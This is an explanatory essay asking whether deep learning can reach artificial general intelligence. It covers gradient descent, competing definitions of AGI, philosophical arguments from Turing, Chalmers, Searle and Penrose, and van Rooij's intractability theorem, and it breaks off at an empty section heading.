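# Whether Deep Learning Is Enough to Reach Artificial General Intelligence, and When

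## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across the broad range of intellectual tasks. In deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, engineers train many-layered neural networks by adjusting their numerical weights step by step to reduce error on data or increase a reward. Even the researchers who built the field disagree about whether deep learning can lead to AGI, and how soon.

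The idea behind deep learning dates back to at least the late 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts the strength of the connections between its units with experience. By the early 1970s most of the field had moved to hand-coded rules. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections, for instance, and wrote down the answers as hundreds of if-then statements. Learned networks returned to favour after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Since a new network design called the transformer appeared in 2017, developers have kept getting better results by building bigger networks. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, says there is little hard evidence that this trend is about to stop, though the scientists it covers expect scaling to fall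 short of human level.

### How deep learning works

A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for pieces of text, and they pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear step to the total, often just replacing it with zero if it is negative. Without that step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

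The network's weights store what it has learned. In a network for images, the first layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that these features emerge from training and are not written in by hand.

Training usually starts from random weights, so the first outputs are useless. Engineers choose a formula, the loss, that measures how wrong an output is. For every weight, the computer then works out how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small way in the direction that lowers the loss:

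new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and estimates a taxi fare as w times the distance. A 2-kilometre ride cost €10. If w starts at 3, the estimate is €6, and with squared error as the loss, the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so a slightly higher w would give a lower loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The estimate rises to €7.60 and the loss drops to 5.76. A second step brings w to 4.28 and the loss to about 2.1. Further steps bring w closer to 5, where the estimate is exact. Too large a learning rate can increase the loss. At 0.3, the first step would overshoot to w = 7.8 and nearly double the loss.

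Large models do this with hundreds of billions of weights. The backpropagation algorithm makes it practical by working backwards from the output, layer by layer, to compute the gradient for every weight in one pass. The loss depends on the task. For a network that predicts text, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece of text that came next. That is about 1.39 if the probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%.

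Gradient descent finds weights that lower the loss on the training data. This doesn't guarantee that the same weights will work well in situations unlike that data. For example, a formula fitted to fares for short city rides will misprice an airport trip that has a flat rate. Much of the disagreement over deep learning is about how well networks trained on a large part of everything people have written can handle situations unlike their training data.

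### What a 2026 system adds

Most of the systems people now argue about are built around a large language model (LLM), a deep network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which use a mechanism called "attention" to give more weight to the words that matter most for interpreting a passage.

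After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. Sometimes the reward reflects what human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, a computer can determine the reward by checking whether the answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. This matters for AGI because pretraining rewards a model for continuing text as its writers did, whereas a checkable reward depends only on being right, so it can favour a solution that no person ever wrote down. However, such rewards require something to check against, which much human work lacks.

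Developers also train models to reason at length before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that answered immediately said "a sugar cube" and gave reasons for it. A reasoning model worked through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean. Generating the extra text takes computing power each time someone uses the model, and the reasoning can still stray from the problem or repeat itself.

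Finally, developers surround the model with software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory, or a computer to run programs on, and lets it take many steps towards a goal. They call the result an agent.

Together these additions have made the systems much more capable. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* cautions that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that a model could solve such a problem yet struggle to plan a wedding. Whether such a model would count as generally intelligent depends on what the term means.

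### Three definitions and the bars they set

The most abstract of the common definitions comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. They turned the sentence into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

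Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, capped at 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. The sum includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low by this measure because it does very well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

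This measure does not specify what score counts as AGI. One could call a machine an AGI once it scores as high as a typical adult, but nobody can compute either score, because K is not computable and can only be approximated. The measure also ignores the computing resources needed to run the agent.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a poll of 2,778 AI researchers, used high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the milestone for respondents to date. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider when HLMI would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, so HLMI requires excellent robots and software.

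In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of scientists, economists, forecasters and others, was given a different threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its two conditions. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

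The panel's AGI and HLMI could each arrive without the other. Suppose a company sells a system that beats nine in ten professionals at practically everything they do at a desk, in every profession, for three times their wages. The system meets the panel's definition of AGI, but it is not HLMI because it costs more than the workers and cannot do physical work such as fitting a boiler. If a laboratory instead has machines that do all human work, including physical work, better than anyone and for less money, but keeps them in-house, it has HLMI. The machines would not meet the panel's definition of AGI until they went on sale.

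Small changes in wording can matter as much as these differences of substance. AI Impacts asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, though one would expect similar dates because an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

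*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when its effects on society become visible. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

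Because the standard for AGI shifts so easily, some people say it has already been met. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, has said so, but according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a more serious case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature* that argues it does. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims replace the original idea, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, with high test scores. They are right that the standard has changed, but the older one they appeal to, Legg and Hutter's, sets no threshold that a machine must reach to qualify.

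### Five claims that people run together

Even with a definition fixed, "Will deep learning get us to AGI?" bundles several claims:

1. Machine general intelligence is possible.
2. Deep learning, with suitable additions, can reach it.
3. Scaling present methods alone can reach it.
4. It will come soon.
5. It is inevitable.

Scaling means making the same kind of system larger, with more data and computation but no new kind of method. If scaling alone is enough, then deep learning is enough, and if deep learning is enough, then machine general intelligence is possible. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, a proof that thinking machines are possible would not be evidence that training on text is the way to build one. Timing is a separate question, because AGI could come soon by some other route, or deep learning could be the right route and take eighty years.

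Three of the phrases in the list are vague. "Present methods" meant something narrower a few years ago, when progress came mostly from larger pretraining runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use. Someone who predicted in 2022 that larger pretraining runs would not be enough may have been right and still have badly underestimated the progress that followed. "Suitable additions" is too broad, since with enough additions the claim becomes hard to refute, and deep learning might end up as a minor part of the system. "Soon" can cover very different lengths of time. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stipulated that "before long" meant within centuries, while Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was talking in 2026 about the next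 couple of years.

Chalmers holds that machines can match human intelligence. In 2010 he thought it more likely than not that they would do so before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He saw software as a bigger obstacle than hardware because no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. His conclusion holds only in the absence of what he calls defeaters: disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, or active efforts to prevent them.

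Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects machines to reach human level eventually, but he regards LLMs as a dead end because they lack a model of the physical world. His alternative still uses deep learning, applied to video and other sensory data. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also denies that LLMs lead directly to AGI, but he thinks they are missing symbols, the explicit rules and variables of older AI. He writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that deep learning is not dead and that forms of it that work well with symbols may eventually thrive.

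The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further, arguing in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible.

| | Possible | Deep learning plus additions | Scaling alone | Soon | Inevitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers (in 2010) | Yes | – | No, the algorithms were missing | Probably not before 2040 | No |
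| LeCun | Yes | Yes, with learned world models | No | Not within five years | – |
| Marcus | Yes, by implication | Perhaps, joined to symbols | No | No | – |
| Landgrebe and Smith | No | No | No | No | No |

A dash means that the works named above give no clear view on that claim. All four rows have "No" under "Scaling alone" and share no other answer, so a good argument against scaling alone would leave most of the dispute unresolved. Only Landgrebe and Smith reject the possibility of AGI, and if AGI is impossible, the other four claims are also false.

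## The argument that thought is computation and can be reproduced in machines

The usual argument that machines can match human intelligence starts from the brain, a physical object that thinks. This shows that some physical objects can think, but it takes several more steps to conclude that a computer could. Philosophers set out these steps as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

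### Harris's three assumptions

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a 2016 TED talk, told his audience that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible must find something wrong with one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will go on improving their intelligent machines.
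3. Human beings are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

He supported the point about information processing by noting that machines already outperform people at many narrow tasks and that the atoms in our heads produce general intelligence. He expected people to keep improving their machines unless something like a nuclear war stopped them, because intelligence is their most valuable resource and they badly want cures for cancer and Alzheimer's. He pictured intelligence as a scale with a chicken low down, most people further up and the mathematician John von Neumann above them, and saw no reason for von Neumann to be the peak. He argued that a machine could surpass us through speed alone. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

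Only the assumption about information processing bears on whether human-level AI is possible. The other two are about whether people will build it and how far it might surpass them. The information-processing assumption combines two ideas, that matter can be intelligent and that running the right program is enough to make it so. Harris (2015), in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, called the brain 1,200 cc of "salty porridge" and saw no reason why an advanced digital computer couldn't do what the porridge does. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, similarly concluded that nothing in principle prevents general intelligence in machines, since they too consist of matter. The brain proves the first idea, but the second needs a further argument, since kidneys also consist of matter and no computer program filters blood.

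Harris also claimed that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress at all will get us there if we keep going. This is mathematically wrong. If machines close a quarter of today's gap to human level this decade, an eighth in the next, a sixteenth in the one after, and so on, they will improve forever but never get more than halfway. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this point against Chalmers's argument that smarter-than-human machines would lead to far smarter ones. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers answered that he had set a minimum size for each step, which Harris did not do.

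### Chalmers's emulation argument

For human-level AI, by which he means AI at least as intelligent as an average person, Chalmers offers an argument with three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulated brain would be a human-level AI.

It follows that human-level AI will exist before long, unless something such as a global disaster prevents it. Emulating a system means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A program that emulated a brain might store numbers for the state of every neuron and connection. It would take in signals from a camera and microphone, calculate from moment to moment how each neuron affected its neighbours, and send the results to a loudspeaker or robot arm.

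Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ appears to be a machine, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He derives the premise about emulation from the claims that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes and that a close enough simulation of those processes will emulate any machine. Steady progress in simulating biological systems also gives the premise some support. The premise that an emulation would be an AI is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour and the emulation would behave as a brain does.

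Engineers could copy the brain by brute force without first having a theory of intelligence, and work out afterwards why the copy was intelligent. Chalmers made this point in reply to a critic who thought that designing such a system required complete self-knowledge. Unlike Harris's argument, this one does not assume that intelligence is information processing, just as meteorologists can simulate a storm without assuming that the storm computes anything.

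A dualist in the tradition of Descartes could still deny that the brain is a machine, on the grounds that a non-physical mind acts on it and changes what it does. If nobody could emulate or artificially create that influence, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this strong form of it, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

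### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence by a mechanical process, so people should be able to produce it too, and much faster, since they can plan ahead and evolution cannot. Alan Turing (1950) had made a similar comparison in the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He proposed building a simple "child" machine, teaching it, and trying another design if it learned badly. He noted that natural selection has to wait for random mutations, whereas an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix.

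But evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who study the long-term prospects of AI, pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it failed on a billion billion others. Our existence is therefore weak evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. One partial answer is that intelligence seems to have evolved more than once on Earth, for example in octopuses, and this evidence doesn't depend on our own existence in the same way. Another, which some philosophers defend, is that one's own existence favours theories on which there are many observers, and there would be many more if intelligence evolved easily. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to both answers, but by 2012 he thought it best to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on the emulation argument.

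### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

The emulation argument works only if computers can simulate the physical processes in a brain. Many writers have thought that a result from the 1930s guarantees this.

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. A finite table of instructions determines what it writes, which way it moves and what it does next. He showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine. A modern computer is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory.

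Turing wanted to define what a person can calculate by rote. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, lists what makes such a method "effective". It has a finite number of exact instructions, gives the result in a finite number of steps, could in principle be carried out by a person with only pencil and paper, and takes no insight or ingenuity. Long division is an effective method. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Logicians have little doubt about it, partly because many different attempts to define "effective method" precisely have all produced the same set of calculations.

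The thesis is about what clerks can compute, not everything that happens in nature. Some well-defined tasks are beyond any Turing machine. For example, if we number all the Turing machines, we can define h(n) as 1 if machine n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Each value of h is definite, but no single Turing machine can compute them all. Most mathematical functions are also uncomputable, because the possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many functions to number that way.

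Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, uses Copeland's term "Church–Turing fallacy" for the argument that, because the brain is a mechanism, the Church–Turing thesis implies that a Turing machine can simulate it. The argument gives no reason to think that what the brain does is computable. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, for instance, wrote that a standard computer with enough memory and time could display any systematic pattern of responses, but the function h is a systematic pattern that no standard computer can display. In The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini reports finding the fallacy in his own article on artificial intelligence after it was printed in an encyclopedia.

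### Physical versions of the thesis

The emulation argument depends on a claim about physics, and there are several candidates. Piccinini distinguishes a modest and a bold version of the physical Church–Turing thesis. The physicist David Deutsch stated a principle about perfect simulation in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), which Quanta Magazine (2015) states more cautiously.

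| Version | Claim | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute whatever any physical computing device can compute | Open, though plausible for devices that people could build |
| Bold | A Turing machine can compute the behaviour of every physical system | False if any process is truly random |
| Church–Turing–Deutsch principle | A universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system | Fails for classical physics with a Turing machine |
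| Cautious form of that principle | A universal quantum computer can efficiently simulate any finite physical system as closely as one likes | Nobody has derived it from the laws of physics |

The modest version is still open because one can describe machines that would violate it, and nobody knows whether physics allows them. For example, a computer that took one second over its first step and half as long over each step as the one before would finish infinitely many steps within two seconds, and could work out any value of h. Piccinini sees little reason to think that neurons have access to the exotic resources such designs require, such as peculiar kinds of space-time. But the modest version covers only devices that compute, so it can't be applied to the brain until someone has shown that the brain computes.

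A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate classical physics because it works in discrete steps, while quantities such as position and voltage vary continuously. The cautious form of the claim requires only an approximation. It cannot be proved until there is a theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, though the lack of such a theory matters more for evaporating black holes than for brains.

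Approximation has limits too. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow exponentially, so a simulation soon diverges from the original, and no calculation can predict a truly random event. Piccinini concludes that, by any demanding standard of accuracy, it is far from true that computers can approximate every physical system. This counts against Chalmers's claim that computers can simulate microscopic processes arbitrarily closely, but it weakens his conclusion much less, because an AI has to behave as intelligently as a person would, which doesn't require predicting what a particular person will say.

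Turing argued that a digital computer could imitate a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, even though it could not predict the analyser's exact output. If asked for the value of π, the computer could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. A simulated brain could likewise diverge from the original and still be a brain of the same kind.

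Emulation therefore depends on a claim about brains in particular, that a computer can reproduce whatever in them matters for intelligence accurately enough to be useful. No theorem guarantees this, and Copeland's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute. Landgrebe and Smith reject the physical thesis. Still, nobody has found a process in the brain that looks uncomputable, and I doubt anyone would suspect the heart or the liver of having one.

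### Computationalism and functionalism

Computationalism goes further than the emulation argument by holding that thinking is itself a form of computation, which the brain carries out. In the psychologist Steven Pinker's account, knowledge consists of patterns in matter or energy that correspond systematically to states of the world, and reasoning transforms those patterns by physical operations that preserve the correspondence. He explains purpose as control, in which a system compares its current state with a goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does on a small scale. He adds that artificial systems that achieve intelligence confirm the idea. Such systems show that computation can produce intelligent behaviour, but the brain might produce it in some other way.

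Piccinini treats whether thought is computation as a question for neuroscience. Some mechanisms compute, such as digital computers, and some don't, such as stomachs. Computationalism is true only if neural mechanisms compute and their computations explain our mental capacities. Even if the bold physical thesis were true, it would apply to stomachs as much as to brains, so it could not explain what is special about thinking.

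A related doctrine, functionalism, explains why the material of a mind might not matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), a mental state's type depends on the role it plays in a system, not on its internal makeup. For example, seeing wet streets tends to cause the belief that it is raining, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, tends to make people pick up an umbrella. If believing that it is raining is just having a state with the right causes and effects, then a silicon system with such a state believes that it is raining.

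Functionalism gained ground against an older theory that sensations are brain processes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares that theory to the identity of water and H2O, where you never find one without the other. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that many different physical states could be the same mental state, an idea now called multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as an example.

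Functionalism makes the material irrelevant only among materials that can play the role. A knife doesn't have to be made of steel, for example, but one made of butter can't slice bread. Which materials can play the role has to be found out by experiment.

### Objections to intelligent behaviour

Some critics deny that a computer could ever do what people do. Others accept that it could but deny that it would understand or feel anything. Only the first objection, if correct, would rule out AGI as most people define it.

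The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that no machine can match the human mind. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. For each such system, he showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas argued that humans can see that G is true, while a machine that reasons by the system's rules cannot prove it.

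Turing had answered an objection of this kind eleven years earlier. He wrote that nobody had offered any proof that the human intellect is free from such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to be smug about a machine's failures. Outwitting one machine also doesn't show that a person can outwit them all, since another machine might answer the same question correctly. The claim that we simply see the truth of G also has a gap. We can show that G is true if the system is consistent, but a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To drop the "if", we would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody is in a position to know that about a system complicated enough to describe a whole human mind.

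The physicist Roger Penrose also drew on Gödel, and argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. Machine intelligence would still be possible in that case, but deep learning runs on ordinary digital computers, and if Penrose were right, no amount of training on them would emulate human thought. Anyone who expects AGI from deep learning therefore has to reject his Gödelian argument, and Turing's points are good reasons to do so.

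The logician Selmer Bringsjord has similarly argued that people belong to a class of systems more powerful than any Turing machine. Chalmers found little reason to believe this. He added that a difference in intelligence need not be a difference in computational class. The abilities of mice, apes and Einstein may all be within the range of a Turing machine, and nothing suggests that Einstein's were near the upper limit of that range.

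In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected on other grounds, arguing that human beings do not think by following explicit rules, as the AI programs of the time did. Turing had already considered a simple form of this objection. A driver can learn to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but these rules do not cover a fault that turns both on together. Turing agreed that no rulebook could cover every such case. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to the body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The lack of a complete set of rules of conduct does not show that there are no complete laws of behaviour, which are all a machine needs.

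Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanical system, perhaps one like a neural network. His objection therefore applies much more strongly to hand-coded AI than to deep learning. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, but they don't write a rule for broken traffic lights. Whether networks learn to handle such cases well is a separate, harder question.

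### Objections to understanding and consciousness

The philosopher John Searle thinks it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain, though he appeals to "Church's thesis" in the way that Copeland criticises. But he denies that running a program could be enough for a mind. In his Chinese room argument, he imagines sitting in a room and following, step by step, a program for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. He argues that a program deals only with syntax, the formal rules for handling symbols, and that syntax alone does not supply semantics, the meanings of the symbols.

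Critics commonly reply that Searle is only one part of the system. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either, so the understanding might belong to the room as a whole. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Philosophers remain divided. Chalmers disagrees with Searle, and holds that a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs will also duplicate the important inner aspects of mind.

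The dispute matters less for AGI than it might seem. Searle's example assumes that the room gives excellent answers, and the definitions of AGI and HLMI that researchers use for forecasts are based on what a machine can do and at what cost. A machine could meet these definitions, and take over most office work, even if Searle were right that it understood nothing.

Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor, had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by that standard, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, since they would have to be that person to know. In practice, he said, people follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its own sonnet, and the machine answering that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a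 winter's day. If the machine kept giving answers like these, he doubted that Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance. Turing accepted that consciousness remained a mystery, but he thought people could settle whether machines could play the imitation game without first solving that mystery.

Chalmers sets these objections aside by stipulating that, for the purposes of his argument, intelligence is wholly a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. He does so because systems whose outputs look superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or "truly" intelligent. Since his argument concerns only behaviour, it can't be used to determine whether such a system would feel pain.

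Recent biological views of mind focus on that gap. In *Simulation Scenarios*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) disputes claims about perfect simulation that Chalmers relies on. In one passage, Chalmers supposes that a computer perfectly simulates every brain cell and all the interactions between them. He uses such suppositions to argue that the mind is "substrate-neutral", meaning that it doesn't depend on what it is made of, and that a purely simulated being could have human experience. Neuroscience gives some support to doubts like Godfrey-Smith's. Brain cells do much more than fire or stay silent, and their chemistry and metabolism affect how they process information, so fewer materials may be able to do a neuron's job than Putnam assumed.

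This is a serious challenge for consciousness. A simulated stomach digests no food, and experience, like digestion, might need the real chemistry. For behaviour, a simulated calculator is a better comparison, because its sums are real sums. A proof or diagnosis from an emulated brain would be as good as the same one from a living brain. If chemistry affects what the brain does, programmers would have to simulate it too, which would take more computing power. Chalmers gives a similar answer to critics who think AI would lack a body or a culture. He says engineers could put the system in a robot among other intelligent beings, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain.

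### Method and date

Together, these arguments make a strong case that machines can in principle do what human brains do, but they don't show how to build such a machine. Chalmers listed four possible methods: emulating a brain, evolving a population of programs, writing the program directly, and machine learning. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but didn't rule out the others. Deep learning is a form of machine learning, so it remains a possible method. The emulation argument gives it no particular support, though, because an LLM learns from text that people have written rather than copying the processes in their brains.

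Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, which was why he worked so hard to answer objections. He guessed that a program able to play the imitation game well would need no more than about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers could write it in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He favored teaching a child machine as a quicker method.

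Turing also gave an example of how hard it is to infer a machine's program from its behaviour. He had written a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. At two seconds each, a thousand years of questions would cover fewer than two in every million of the possible numbers. Turing used the example against people who infer that human behaviour has no laws because nobody has found them. It also suggests that a complete record of what people say and do might not reveal how their brains produce it. This is a limited obstacle for deep learning, because human behaviour is far more regular than the output of a program written to baffle people, and a network can succeed by finding a different program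 that does the same job.

The argument is even less precise about dates. Its "before long" can stretch to centuries, so it would be just as sound if human-level AI arrived in 2030 or in 2290. Chalmers, who defends it, did not expect human-level AI before 2040. In his 2012 reply, he gave seat-of-the-pants estimates for emulation. He thought scientists would more than likely be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters in the structure of neurons and the brain, and a third century for the body and its environment.

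## Attempts to prove that learning from data cannot reach human intelligence

Some researchers accept that the brain is a physical mechanism but doubt that anyone will find the right program for human intelligence. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues also accept that thinking is computation, but say they have proved that learning from data to behave like a person would take an astronomical amount of time. Landgrebe and Smith, who call themselves strict materialists, argue that nobody can obtain the mathematical models an intelligent machine would need.

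### The AI-by-Learning problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample situations and people's behavior in them without error or bias, and can use any machine-learning method, including those not yet invented.

They encode each situation s as a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour as another string. B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

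Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly sampled situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. Ingenia's method may fail most of the time, as long as it succeeds with some probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, provided they shrink no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n. Suppose every situation calls for a yes or a no, and people all agree on which. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n, a program that is right 50.1% of the time would pass.

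Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made Ingenia's task this easy. They reason that if even this task is infeasible, real engineers working with messy data from the internet must face a harder one.

They use "infeasible" in the technical sense of "intractable", which describes a problem that no tractable method solves. A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

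### The Ingenia theorem

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a source of examples, each a string of n binary digits with a label of 0 or 1. The solver must decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

The number of possible programs doubles with every extra binary digit of length, so trying every program to tell these cases apart is infeasible, and there seems to be no general shortcut. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, settling a long-standing question. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture known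 as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

Now suppose that Ingenia had a tractable method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, test the resulting program on fresh strings, repeat this a moderate number of times, and keep the program that scored best. That program will very probably do better than chance if a perfect short program exists, and can't if none exists. Because that program's score distinguishes the two cases, a tractable method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues call their conclusion, that AI-by-Learning is intractable, the Ingenia theorem.

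They infer that nobody will build human-level AI by machine learning in the next few decades, and that rigorous testing would expose any system that seems close as a "decoy". They extend this to single abilities such as language or reasoning, because each must deal with an unlimited range of situations. Building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help either, they argue, because if engineers could tractably build the pieces and join them, they could tractably build the whole.

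### An arbitrary distribution in place of people

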